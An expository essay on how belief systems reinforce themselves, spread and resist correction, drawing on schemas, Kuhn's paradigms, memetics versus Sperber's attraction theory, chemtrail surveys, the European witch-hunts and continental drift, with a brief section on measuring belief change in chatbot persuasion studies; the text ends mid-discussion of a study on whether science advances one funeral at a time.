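# How Ideas Reinforce Themselves, Spread and Resist Correction, and What This Means for AI Persuasion

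## What schemas, paradigms and memes have in common

Several disciplines study how ideas hold together, pass between people and survive criticism. Psychologists use the concept of a schema, an organised body of knowledge in one person's mind. Philosophers and historians of science use the paradigm, the shared examples, assumptions and standards within which a scientific community works. Students of cultural evolution use the meme, a unit of culture that, on their view, people copy from one another and that competes with rivals. The three concepts come from different decades and address different problems, but the people who introduced them all thought that an idea's survival depends on more than whether it is true. How ideas spread and survive has mattered more in practice since chatbots began to talk with very large numbers of people.

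Writers on the subject often combine three claims that need separate evidence. Reinforcement means that the parts of a belief system support one another, so accepting one makes the next easier to accept. Transmission means that a belief passes from person to person. Resistance means that people keep a belief when they meet evidence against it. A single everyday case seems to involve all three, and it can help show how much evidence each one needs.

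### A belief about lines in the sky

Jet aircraft leave trails of ice particles called contrails, which soon vanish in dry air but can persist and grow in humid air. Some people believe that the lasting ones are "chemtrails", chemicals that a government or an elite secretly sprays to change the weather or control the population. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,076 Americans on whether their government runs a secret programme of this kind. 9.9% answered "completely true" and 10.3% "somewhat true", while 38.9% were unsure.

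One Californian whom the team interviewed gave an idea of how much such a belief can absorb. Tests of local snow and water had turned up aluminium and barium. The interviewee traced the metals to jet fuel, and the jet fuel then accounted for a dimmed Pacific, rivers without fish, missing birds and bees, and finally climate change itself, which the interviewee now thought scientists had misread. That is reinforcement in miniature. Each observation made the spraying more credible, and the spraying told the person what the next observation meant. (Aluminium and barium are ordinary constituents of soil and dust, so their presence in snow needs no aircraft.)

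A general belief can link specific claims that don't directly support each other. *What about building 7?*, a study of online arguments about the attacks of 11 September 2001, found that supporters of conspiracy theories spent more effort attacking the official explanation than building an alternative. This suggests that disbelief in officials holds the system together, while the details can vary. *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style* describes earlier research in which participants who believed more strongly that Princess Diana had faked her own death also believed more strongly that she had been murdered. The researchers explained this by a higher-order belief that the authorities deceive. However, the same correlation could appear without anybody believing a contradiction if most participants firmly reject both stories and a few are lukewarm about both.

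The chemtrail story has spread on social media. Tingley and Wagner (2017), in *Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media*, classified posts from 2008 to 2017 about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Chemtrail posts made up 61% of the total, and neutral reporting of the science 6%. But a few accounts can write many posts, so the share of posts doesn't measure the share of people who believe the story. When Buck and colleagues asked their respondents what first came to mind about solar geoengineering, only 1.3% mentioned chemtrails, though about 20% agreed with the idea when asked about it directly.

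The surveys also don't show a clear epidemic pattern. The combined share of people who chose "completely", "partly" or "somewhat" true was about 17% in 2010, between 28% and 38% in 2016, and about 20% in the newest survey. The 2010 sample also covered Canada and Britain, and the wording changed between surveys, so these figures are weak evidence of a trend.

As for resistance to correction, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has denied the chemtrails story more than once. The Christian Science Monitor covered a 2015 denial under the headline *EPA debunks 'chemtrails,' further fueling conspiracy theories*, but the article supports only the milder claim that the denial left believers unsatisfied. In 2025 the agency published a web page, *Information on Contrails from Aircraft*, which treats "chemtrails" as an inaccurate name for contrails. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised to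 meet the public's questions "head on", as E&E News reported in *Zeldin confronts furor over weather tampering, vows ‘total transparency’*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary in the same administration, congratulated him on breaking a "Deep State Omerta" about mass poisoning, although the EPA's page contradicts Kennedy, as the news site NOTUS pointed out. But Kennedy was responding to Zeldin's announcement, so his post may show only that he mistook a promise of openness for a confession, before or without reading the denial.

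Scholars have long described this pattern. *Conspiracy Theories* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2008) calls such theories "self-sealing" because believers may take attempts to refute them as further proof. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, explains that the institution doing the debunking comes to look like an accomplice. *The New Conspiracists*, in Dissent, quotes the historian Bernard Bailyn, who wrote of conspiracy thinking in the era of the American Revolution that "denial only confirmed it". These sources describe what some believers do but do not establish how many do it, and a survey that questions each person once cannot show whether any of them met a denial and carried on believing.

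### One mind, a community, a population

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, brought the word schema into the study of memory with *Remembering* (1932). He meant an active organisation of past experience that people use to rebuild an event when they recall it, which makes memory drift towards the familiar. Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, used the word for patterns of action and thought that a child applies to new experience and revises when the experience doesn't fit. The cognitive scientist David Rumelhart later described schemas more mechanically, as having slots, such as the buyer, the seller and the price in a purchase, which people fill with the usual value when they are empty. Someone with a well-developed schema of secret government programmes has a slot for the cover-up, and can fill it before seeing any evidence of one.

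Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm supplies scientists with puzzles to solve in normal periods. Kuhn used the word in several ways, sometimes for a model piece of research that students learn to imitate and sometimes for the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides daily work. He later renamed this network a "disciplinary matrix", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kuhn also argued that sciences replace their paradigms in revolutions, but this does not follow from the definition.

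The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by analogy with "gene". His examples included tunes, catchphrases and fashions; internet memes are one narrow kind. If people copy ideas, the copies vary, and some variants are copied more than others, then ideas should evolve, and those that last will be the ones that are good at getting copied. (Critics dispute whether people copy ideas or rebuild them each time.) Dawkins also thought that memes could reinforce one another. The threat of hell, for example, strengthens belief in God, and a teaching that praises faith without evidence discourages questions that might undermine it. His account therefore covers how ideas gain strength and resist correction, as well as how they spread.

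Schemas, paradigms and memes exist at different levels, so studying them takes different evidence. A schema is in one person's head. A paradigm needs a community whose members train their successors, and a meme needs a population, in which a researcher can count how many people carry it and track whether the number is growing. A memory experiment that tests volunteers individually may reveal a great deal about schemas, but it doesn't show whether scientists in a field will change their minds. Survey totals don't show how one respondent's beliefs support each other.

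### Any one without the others

A catchy tune can spread through an office in a morning, though it contains no claims that could support one another or be contradicted by evidence.

A belief can resist correction without spreading. For example, a man might be certain that his neighbours have replaced his furniture with exact copies, even though receipts and photographs show otherwise and nobody he tells believes him. *Is it pathological to believe conspiracy theories?* discusses an old psychodynamic explanation of delusions, in which the false belief makes an overwhelming reality easier to bear. The article acknowledges that this explanation is hard to test, but if it is right, such a belief could last for years without anyone else sharing it.

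Beliefs can reinforce one another without being hard to change. In a half-finished crossword, each answer is supported by the letters it shares with its neighbours, and the solver grows more confident with each one. But if the solver then finds an answer they are sure of that doesn't fit, they have to erase a whole corner, because the answers that share letters with a wrong one become doubtful too. Whether a set of mutually supporting beliefs holds or collapses depends on what the person does with whatever doesn't fit, which has to be found out case by case.

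The three interact. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) treats conspiracy theories as narratives that circulate together, and draws on earlier work which found that people more readily accept a story that fits what they already believe. Reinforcement inside one person's mind can therefore help a story spread to another person, if that person already holds beliefs that fit it. The story should spread more slowly among people who lack those beliefs.

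### When holding on is reasonable

Resistance to correction can be rational. In the early nineteenth century, the planet Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory of gravity. Rather than give up the theory, some astronomers gave up an auxiliary assumption, a secondary belief on which the calculation also relied. They had assumed that all the planets were known. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune close to where the revised calculation had placed it.

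A numerical example shows why this was sensible. Suppose a physicist is 99% sure of a theory and gets a reading that is five times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. The odds in favour of the theory drop from 99 to 1 to about 20 to 1, so the physicist should still be about 95% sure. A colleague who began at 50% should fall to about 17% on the same reading. Both have responded correctly, but the first will seem stubborn to an onlooker.

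The same reasoning applies to official denials. Richard Nixon's White House denied any part in the Watergate burglary, and reporters who had taken the denial as final would have missed a real conspiracy. Guilty and innocent agencies will both deny a charge, so the denial is weak evidence in either direction, and a believer may reasonably give it little weight. But it could count as proof of the conspiracy only if guilty agencies issued denials more reliably than innocent ones, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

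Each rescue of a theory also adds a claim that has to be true, which makes the theory less probable. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) gives an example of Socratic questioning for someone who thinks the Earth is flat: thousands of pilots and sailors navigate with maps of a globe, so are they all in on the secret? The believer can answer yes, but a plot that needs all of them is less probable than one that needs only a few. Philosophers have not found a clear way to distinguish reasonable rescues from desperate ones, and some that looked desperate at the time turned out to be right.

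### How researchers measure a change of mind

A large language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by first training to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot is such a model behind a chat window. An AI agent is a language model with memory and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that acts over many steps. Persuasion researchers can leave aside whether such a system believes anything, since they measure its effect on the person who reads its words.

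Studies usually measure changes in belief by asking participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The statement may come from the researchers or the participant. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how dialogues with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs, participants described in their own words a theory they found credible, then answered a follow-up prompt about the evidence, events or experiences that had led them to it. Such answers allow a chatbot to address each person's own reasons, which a leaflet cannot do.

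Participants change their ratings even when nobody argues with them, so a trial needs a control group. Researchers randomly assign people to the persuasive conversation or a neutral activity, then compare the two groups. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Average agreement (0–100) | Before | Straight after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the belief with a chatbot | 80 | 64 | 68 |
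| Discussed something unrelated | 80 | 78 | 78 |

The first group's score fell by 16 points, but the second's fell by 2 without any persuasion, so the effect of the conversation is 14 points. Researchers often call these percentage points, which are easy to confuse with per cent. A fall from 80 to 64 is 16 points on the scale but 20% of the starting value, and a headline writer can use whichever figure sounds better.

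To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 28, the 14-point effect is 0.5 standard deviations. But the result depends on who is in the study. In a trial that admits only firm believers, ratings will be bunched near the top, perhaps with a standard deviation of 14, and the same shift will be 1.0 standard deviations. An average also doesn't show how the change was distributed. Fourteen points could mean that everyone's belief weakened a little, or that one person in five dropped by 70 points while the rest did not change, and these would be very different findings about resistance.

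The last column shows the follow-up, where the gap between the groups has narrowed from 14 points to 10. Retention, the share of the effect that remains, is therefore about 71%. Some participants don't return for the follow-up, and they may differ from those who do, so careful researchers report how many dropped out of each group.

Even a high retention figure doesn't show whether a new opinion resists correction, reinforces itself or spreads. The opinion may have lasted because nobody challenged it, so a researcher testing resistance would have to present participants with a good opposing argument. To test reinforcement, the researcher would have to find out whether the new opinion made people more ready to accept related beliefs, and whether those beliefs then helped to sustain it. To test transmission, the researcher would have to find out whether participants told anyone else, and whether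 those people changed their minds too.

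## Theories of how ideas pass between minds

When one person communicates an idea to another, the recipient gets only sounds, gestures or marks on a page, and has to form their own idea from these. Theories differ on how much of the new idea comes from the sender and how much from the recipient. Memetics treats communication as copying, with occasional mistakes. The anthropologist Dan Sperber treats it as reconstruction, so that two people may end up with similar ideas mainly because they already think alike. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who build mathematical models of cultural evolution, accept that individuals copy badly but argue that a population can still keep a tradition intact.

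The disagreement matters for correcting errors. If people copy ideas accurately, a correction will spread as its author wrote it, but if they rebuild what they hear, it may drift back towards the familiar error within a few retellings.

### Ideas as replicators

Dawkins (1976) introduced the word "meme" in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*. He classed memes with genes as replicators, his term for things that get copied and can therefore evolve. A replicator does well if its copies are long-lasting, numerous and accurate. Dawkins admitted he was on "shaky ground" about accuracy, because a scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it, as he had changed the biologist Robert Trivers's ideas in the same book. He replied that the meme of Darwin's theory is only what everyone who understands the theory has in common. But if the parts that people change don't count, memes are copied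 accurately by definition, and no observation could show that they change too fast to evolve.

Dawkins's example of a song is more convincing. Most people sing "For the sake of auld lang syne", although Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne". In a note to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins suggested that the hissing "s" and hard "k" of "sake" carry across a room, so one singer who adds the extra words is easier to hear than many who sing the original. A child who is unsure of the words copies the version they can hear. The variant spreads even though nobody prefers it or benefits from it, which is what Dawkins meant when he wrote that a cultural trait may evolve "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

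The same reasoning could apply to a practice that demands a great sacrifice. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but Dawkins speculated that a teaching of celibacy might flourish if unmarried priests had more time to win over the young. The teaching would also need the support of the rest of the religion. He described an organised church, with its buildings, rituals, laws, music and writings, as a set of memes that assist one another. He called such a set a "meme-complex", which later memeticists shortened to "memeplex". He also conjectured that the ideas in a culture come to form a stable set that is hard for new ideas to invade. He suggested ways to measure how ideas spread, such as counting citations of a scientific idea or sales of a style of shoe, but not how they assist one another or keep new ideas out.

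The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Susan Blackmore took up memes in the 1990s. Dennett likes to ask "cui bono?" (who benefits?) and argues that the answer need not be a person or a group. He compares memes to viruses, most of which don't harm their hosts, and expects only some memes to be harmful. Blackmore's encyclopedia entry *Gene and Meme* adds poems, money, financial institutions and scientific theories to Dawkins's list of memes, because people copy them all with variation and selection. But the label becomes less informative as it covers more things.

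Dawkins himself was more cautious. In 1989 he wrote that his designs on human culture had been "modest almost to vanishing point". He had mainly wanted to show that DNA was not the only possible replicator, and he wasn't sure culture met the conditions for Darwinian evolution.

### Ideas as reconstructions

According to Edge's *An Epidemiology of Representations*, Sperber grew up an atheist with a father who respected religious people, which left him wondering how intelligent, decent people could be so badly mistaken. His "epidemiology of representations" studies why some ideas become common and stable in a population while most do not. He borrowed the name from the study of disease, but he thinks ideas, unlike most viruses, change nearly every time they pass to someone new.

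In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber argued that a causal chain can link very similar versions of something without any memetic inheritance. A copy must be caused by the original, resemble it, and get that resemblance from it. Contagious laughter meets only the first two conditions. One person's laugh sets off a similar laugh in another, but the second person isn't learning how to laugh from the first.

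In Sperber's view, much communication is partly reconstruction. A listener picks up fragments, infers what the speaker meant and fills the gaps from existing knowledge, much as Bartlett thought people do when they remember. Listeners who share expectations will fill the gaps in the same way, so their versions drift towards a common form, which Sperber calls a cultural attractor. An attractor is a statistical pattern in which changes towards a certain form are more common than changes away from it, rather than an object that exerts a pull. The causes may lie in people's minds or in their surroundings, such as a material that a potter can shape in only a few ways.

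The anthropologist Scott Atran likewise argues in *The Trouble with Memes* that information is rarely passed on accurately. It changes constantly as people communicate, but stays within forms that human minds process easily. He expects children to learn those forms most readily and the same forms to appear in different cultures.

Another song that Dawkins discussed fits Sperber's theory better than Dawkins's own. Singers often turn "Britannia, rule the waves" into "Britannia rules the waves". Dawkins thought the extra "s" contributed to this error, but he also noted that the command is easy to mistake for a statement of fact. If so, singers who have only heard the correct words can still make the error, so it can arise independently in different choirs without spreading from one to another.

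### What happens to a detail in ten retellings

An invented example shows how easily a detail can disappear without reconstruction. Suppose a ghost story says that the ghost appeared at midnight, and each person who hears this detail includes it in their own retelling with probability 0.9. If nobody ever restores the detail once it is lost, only about 35% of chains (0.9^10) will still have it after ten retellings.

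Suppose people still drop the detail 10% of the time, but those who hear the story without it now add it half the time, because they expect ghosts to appear at midnight. If *s* is the share of chains that have the detail, the share after the next retelling is 0.9*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*). The share stops changing when losses equal gains, so 0.1*s* = 0.5(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 5/6, or about 83%.

| Retellings | Never restored | Restored half the time | Restored half the time, absent from the original |
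|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 84% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 83% | 83% |
| 20 | 12% | 83% | 83% |

The last column poses the biggest problem for memetics. After ten retellings, midnight appears as often in chains that began without it as in chains that began with it. A folklorist who collected only the late versions might conclude that people had copied the story carefully, even though the original no longer affected whether midnight appeared. This is why Sperber objected that memeticists treat cultural stability as evidence of accurate copying, when they need to explain that stability.

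Restoration also leaves little variation for natural selection to act on. In this example, each retelling removes 60% of the remaining difference between the two sets of chains. A new variant may therefore disappear before any advantage in spreading can build up.

### How a population can outperform its members

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted for the sake of argument the critics' claims that ideas are not discrete units, that transmission is very inaccurate and that people reconstruct what they hear. They denied that any of this rules out stable traditions or cumulative improvement. In one of their models, several strong attractors pull people's varied ideas into a few clusters. These clusters then behave much like the discrete, competing variants of memetics, and weaker preferences about whom to learn from determine which cluster wins. So strong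 attraction doesn't always prevent selection, and may even create the units it acts on.

Their other reply concerns conformity, the tendency to copy the majority. This could work in the ghost story if each newcomer hears it from three people chosen at random and includes midnight only if at least two of them mention it. Tellers who know the detail still omit it one time in ten, and nobody adds it by guessing. The chance *q* that a randomly chosen teller mentions midnight is then 0.9 times the share of people who have the detail, and the share among the next set of newcomers is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. If everybody starts with the detail, the share settles at about 93%, whereas it would fall towards zero if each newcomer heard the story from only one teller.

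But the detail now disappears if its share starts or later falls below about 74%, because too few newcomers hear it twice. Conformity protects ideas that are already common, whether or not they are true or easy to think. Prestige can keep mistakes from building up along a chain if learners keep returning to one admired storyteller, because each learner's mistakes stay with that learner. However, any change the storyteller makes will reach everyone.

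In *Defining and explaining culture* (2008), Sperber and his colleague Nicolas Claidière wrote that much of their disagreement with Richerson and Boyd was only apparent, and accepted that Sperber's misreadings were partly to blame. The two sides still disagreed about how large a part attraction plays in cultural change.

The psychologist Liane Gabora objects to the Darwinian framework itself. In *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013), she argues that a process can fit the equations for replicators without being natural selection. Cells copy DNA without interpreting it, and separately interpret it to build a body, which is why parents don't pass their scars to their children. But people who rework an idea do pass on the reworked version. If she is right, ideas still spread and change, but memeticists need further argument before they can apply the conclusions of evolutionary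 biology to them.

### Whether "meme" says more than "idea"

Memetics did not last as a research programme. Boyd, Richerson and their colleagues attracted scientists who wanted testable hypotheses, while critics dismissed memes as a fancy name for what social scientists already knew. The criticism is fair to many uses of the word. For example, the claim that the chemtrail meme spreads because it is good at spreading is circular, and would mean the same with "idea" in place of "meme". An explanation would have to identify the feature that helps the story spread and give evidence for it other than the spread itself.

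*Comment on Boudry* (2018), a short reply in the philosophy journal *Teorema*, offers a more modest defence of memetics, treating it as a point of view within psychology, sociology and anthropology rather than a science of its own. It argues that physics can't fully explain why E=mc² became an icon, because many people who recognise the equation and pass it on have only the vaguest idea what it means. The rest of the explanation belongs to those other three fields.

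Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, try to show where that point of view is needed. They take up what they call Millikan's challenge, after the philosopher Ruth Millikan, which is to explain how a piece of culture could acquire a purpose that conflicts with the purposes of the people who hold it. They reject "panmemetics", the view that all culture consists of selfish agents. They also refuse to call a practice parasitic merely because it leaves people with fewer descendants. Birth rates fell in nineteenth-century Italy, for example, but the parents may have wanted smaller families. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* uses the same case to introduce the study of cultural inheritance.) Boudry and Hofhuis reserve the term for certain systems of false belief that cultural selection has shaped and that harm the people who hold them. *The scam of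 pseudoscience* applies this approach to pseudoscience, and some recent writers describe chatbot personas as parasites.

The main case in *‘Viral’ Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) is the European witch-hunts. From the fifteenth century, older fears of the Devil, harmful magic and women gradually merged into a new concept of witchcraft, parts of which helped to keep prosecutions going. Witches were believed to gather secretly at night, at the sabbat, so every suspect was assumed to have accomplices to name. They were also believed to fly there, so the accomplices could live far away. Courts treated witchcraft as an exceptional crime and relaxed the limits on torture, so more suspects confessed.

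Around 1590, the witch hunts in and around Trier went beyond earlier limits. Interrogators had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from a suspect, but one suspect there gave 60. Hundreds of people were burned at the stake, including the university's president, Dietrich Flade, who had supervised witch trials. The hunts badly damaged the region, and Trier never repeated them on that scale. But news sheets, sermons and a handbook by Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, spread the ideas behind them, and similar hunts followed in Bamberg, Würzburg and elsewhere. In Holland, by contrast, people who believed in the witches' sabbat at all tended to imagine a modest dance nearby, and trials seldom led to more than a few executions. Hofhuis and Boudry conclude that ideas that happened to cause enormous trials spread because they got the most publicity.

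Hofhuis and Boudry also argue that no person designed the system. Historians have found no hidden plan in the records, about a quarter of the victims were men, and the persecutors rarely got the victims' property. The friar Heinrich Kramer did want more witch-hunting, and wrote the *Hammer of Witches* (1487) to promote it. But the book mentions the sabbat only in passing, and a long lull in the trials followed its publication. They suggest Kramer may not have realised how useful the sabbat would be to his cause.

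The philosopher Mary Midgley had used the same witch-hunts to argue that memes explain nothing and that historians need to study human motives. Hofhuis and Boudry agree that fear drove the persecutors, but they also offer a reason why these particular beliefs came together and spread from places the beliefs had ruined. Their account therefore does more than rename an old observation. But their evidence is weaker than their argument. It consists of a handful of famous hunts and a thought experiment about how Trier would have fared if its people had believed in small sabbats. Harvest failures or weak courts might have made some hunts both larger and more newsworthy, whatever people there believed about the sabbat.

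Reconstruction could also explain part of the pattern. Christians had long told stories about heretics and Jews holding night-time orgies and cannibal rites, so the story of the sabbat was familiar before anyone applied it to witches. Interrogators who tortured suspects and asked them the same leading questions would also get the same confession from people who had never heard of one another.

Evidence from outside Europe does not settle the matter. Gershman (2022), in *Witchcraft beliefs around the world*, found that witchcraft beliefs are more common in countries with weak institutions, which fits an older theory that the beliefs keep order where governments can't. He also found that they are associated with disrupted social relations and high anxiety, but comparisons between countries can't establish causes. Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, examine small-scale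 societies in which people commonly blame death and misfortune on somebody's hidden malice. They think the belief's harms far outweigh any benefits, and they doubt that generally sound habits of learning explain it either. Attraction seems to explain why so many societies blame hidden malice. Boudry and Hofhuis's theory is most useful for explaining much more specific combinations of beliefs, such as the European one of pact, flight and sabbat.

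### Observations that would separate the theories

A researcher could give several groups different versions of a story and see whether the differences last. If people copy accurately, the groups should stay different. If attraction towards a single form is strong, the groups should converge on that form, even those that never received it. If people conform, each group should keep whichever version most of its members started with. The usual chain experiment can't test this last prediction, because it has only one teller and one listener at each step, and the test requires people to hear from several others.

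Dawkins proposed having a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen" and watching whether the error spread. The experiment would need a comparison with choirs where nobody had planted the error. Singers would be reconstructing the line if the extra "s" appeared just as often in those choirs, and copying it if the "s" spread only from the people who had planted it.

To test Boudry and Hofhuis's theory of witch-hunts, historians would have to trace beliefs across many trials, including the small and forgotten ones. The theory implies that new local beliefs that made a hunt larger should appear in later manuals and trials elsewhere more often than those that had no effect on a hunt's size, even after allowing for harvests and the strength of the courts. If new beliefs from small hunts spread just as well, the size of the hunts would not explain which beliefs spread. Finding the same combination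 of beliefs repeatedly in places that had no contact with earlier hunts would strengthen the case for reconstruction.

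## What history and fieldwork show about entrenched belief systems

Historians can follow a set of ideas for a century, and anthropologists can live for years among people who share a set of beliefs. Both can study how a whole community keeps its main ideas through repeated failures, which laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. It is harder to explain why the community keeps them, because a community that does so out of habit and one that does so for good reasons may behave alike for decades, and only later evidence can distinguish the two. The sciences are a good starting point because such evidence often did arrive in scientific disputes.

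### Kuhn's sequence

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes how a field moves from normal science through anomaly and crisis to revolution. In normal science, when a researcher fails to solve one of the paradigm's puzzles, colleagues blame the researcher. Central Connecticut State University's *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Scientific Revolutions* defines an anomaly as an important puzzle that scientists can neither solve nor dismiss as a badly conceived project. Scientists can tolerate a few anomalies for a long time. But if anomalies accumulate, or one of them blocks important work, a crisis begins, in which scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, relax their usual rules and start to propose rivals. Kuhn thought scientists abandon a paradigm only when they have another to replace it.

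Kuhn also thought that a paradigm shapes what counts as evidence, because scientists learn from it which measurements matter, which instruments to trust and what they are likely to see. One of his examples is Uranus, which astronomers recorded as a star at least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781. In 1781 William Herschel, who had a better telescope, saw that it had a disc and announced that it was a comet. Astronomers concluded that it was a planet only after they had failed to fit a comet's orbit to it. Kuhn compared such cases to an experiment in which people misread trick playing cards. The Uranus example supports a modest version of his claim. Expectations delayed the discovery by decades, but astronomers changed their minds fairly quickly once the orbit didn't fit.

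Kuhn argued that supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems a theory must solve, so neither side can prove its case by standards the other accepts. He compared changing sides to a conversion. But he saw some value in resistance, because scientists who gave up a paradigm at the first sign of trouble would never study an anomaly closely enough to learn where the paradigm fails.

### Fifty years of continental drift

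In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. The coastlines and some of the rock formations of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of the same land plants and freshwater reptiles are found on both sides of the Atlantic. Ancient ice sheets left scratches and debris in places that are now hot. Most geologists thought the continents were fixed, and explained the fossils by land bridges that had sunk. Wegener replied that continental rock is lighter than the rock beneath the oceans, so a land bridge couldn't sink.

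Several objections to Wegener's theory were sound. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak. No one could see how a continent would plough through a solid sea floor without crumpling. Wegener also relied on old longitude measurements that appeared to show Greenland moving west by metres a year, and better measurements later did not confirm this.

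The demand for a mechanism is harder to defend, because geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on what caused them, as Naomi Oreskes points out in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999). She argues that American geologists objected mainly because drift clashed with how they worked. They liked to weigh several hypotheses, and Wegener seemed to them to be collecting evidence for a single grand one. Around 1930, the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock might carry the continents. This answered, in principle, the objection that no known force could move them, but nobody could observe the currents and few geologists changed their minds.

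New kinds of evidence ended the dispute. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. In the 1950s, physicists used these rocks to trace the apparent path of the magnetic pole over time. European and North American rocks gave different paths, but the paths line up if the continents are moved together to close the Atlantic. Critics doubted that rocks could keep such a record for so long.

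Geologists found the evidence from the sea floor harder to doubt. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, geophysicists at Cambridge, combined the idea that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards with the idea that the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses. If both are true, the sea floor should carry magnetic stripes symmetrical about the ridge, and their widths should match the times between reversals, which other researchers had dated from lava on land. For example, if the floor moves 2 centimetres a year on each side, a reversal 780,000 years ago should leave a boundary about 16 kilometres from the ridge in both directions. In 1966 a survey across a ridge in the South Pacific showed the symmetry clearly, and the widths agreed with the dates from lava. Within a few years most geologists had accepted plate tectonics, the theory that grew out of this work.

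The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier counts the acceptance of plate tectonics as a success, since the theory went from speculation to textbook example in about a dozen years. He counts from around 1960, though, and counting from Wegener gives half a century. But the magnetic stripes on the seafloor were unknown in the 1920s, so geologists who doubted Wegener then and accepted plate tectonics in 1967 may have been reasonable both times. Some were probably still too dismissive. Alexander du Toit, who knew the matching rocks of South Africa and South America firsthand, made a serious case for continental drift in the 1930s, and most of his northern colleagues ignored it.

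### Protected cores and replaceable parts

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to allow for this kind of stubbornness without excusing all of it. He described science as a contest between research programmes. Supporters of a programme agree not to give up its hard core of claims. When a prediction fails, they instead change the auxiliary assumptions around the core, which Lakatos called the protective belt. (Bayesian philosophers have since tried to calculate how to divide the blame between the core and the assumptions.) A programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures after the fact.

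The discovery of Neptune fits the first description, but the same approach failed with Mercury. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about an eightieth of a degree per century. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to Neptune, proposed that an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit was responsible. Astronomers named it Vulcan, and several reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915 without another planet. Le Verrier's reasoning was as good in 1859 as it had been for Neptune in 1846, which suggests that nobody could have told from the logic alone whether proposing a planet would rescue Newton's theory. Lakatos accepted something like this, allowing that a degenerating programme might recover and setting no limit on how long its supporters could wait. His friend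 and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the standard doesn't rule anything out.

In *Science and Values* (1984), the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued that a scientific community can change its theories, its methods for judging theories, or its aims one at a time, rather than accepting or rejecting all three as a package. Scientists can use the two they have kept to justify changing the third. A historian who compares a field before and after a series of such changes will see a revolution, because the comparison leaves out the steps in between.

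Continental drift fits Laudan's account. He and the historian Rachel Laudan argued in 1989 that geologists had never shared one standard for judging theories. Some valued a theory that explained many known facts, while others would accept one only after it made a surprising prediction that came true. The magnetic stripes on the seafloor satisfied the second group, so geologists agreed on drift without first agreeing on what makes a theory good. If Laudan's account is right, the parts of a scientific belief system depend on one another less than Kuhn thought. Kuhn's own views also changed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* describes how he moved to an evolutionary philosophy of science late in his career.

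### Whether science waits for funerals

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. Darwin likewise expected little from most established naturalists and placed his hope in "young and rising naturalists", in a passage quoted in Nintil's *Age and science*. Kuhn cited both men.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the idea on Darwin's own case in 1978. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. Those who rejected evolution were on average about ten years older than those who accepted it, but age was only a minor factor. The journal's summary, that age had no influence on acceptance, is slightly too strong. A ten-year gap is compatible with a small effect. If a quarter of the scientists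 rejected evolution and ages within each camp had a standard deviation of 12 years, the gap would account for only about 12% of the variation in who accepted it.

The timing also counts against Planck's remark. Scientists who were already working in 1859 and had accepted evolution by 1869 had changed their minds, not been replaced by a new generation. Many biologists accepted that species evolve but continued to doubt natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how they evolve, into the twentieth century. This is the piecemeal change that Laudan described. Plate tectonics fits Planck's remark even less well, because Hektoen International also reports a study in which older geologists accepted it sooner than younger ones.

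In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied ordinary research rather than scientific revolutions. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Using an algorithm that groups papers by topic, without relying on citations or shared authorship, they found 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of leading scientists who were still alive, based on the scientist's age and on a key paper's journal, year, number of authors and citations. They compared how the two sets of subfields changed after the death, excluding the leading scientists' own papers.

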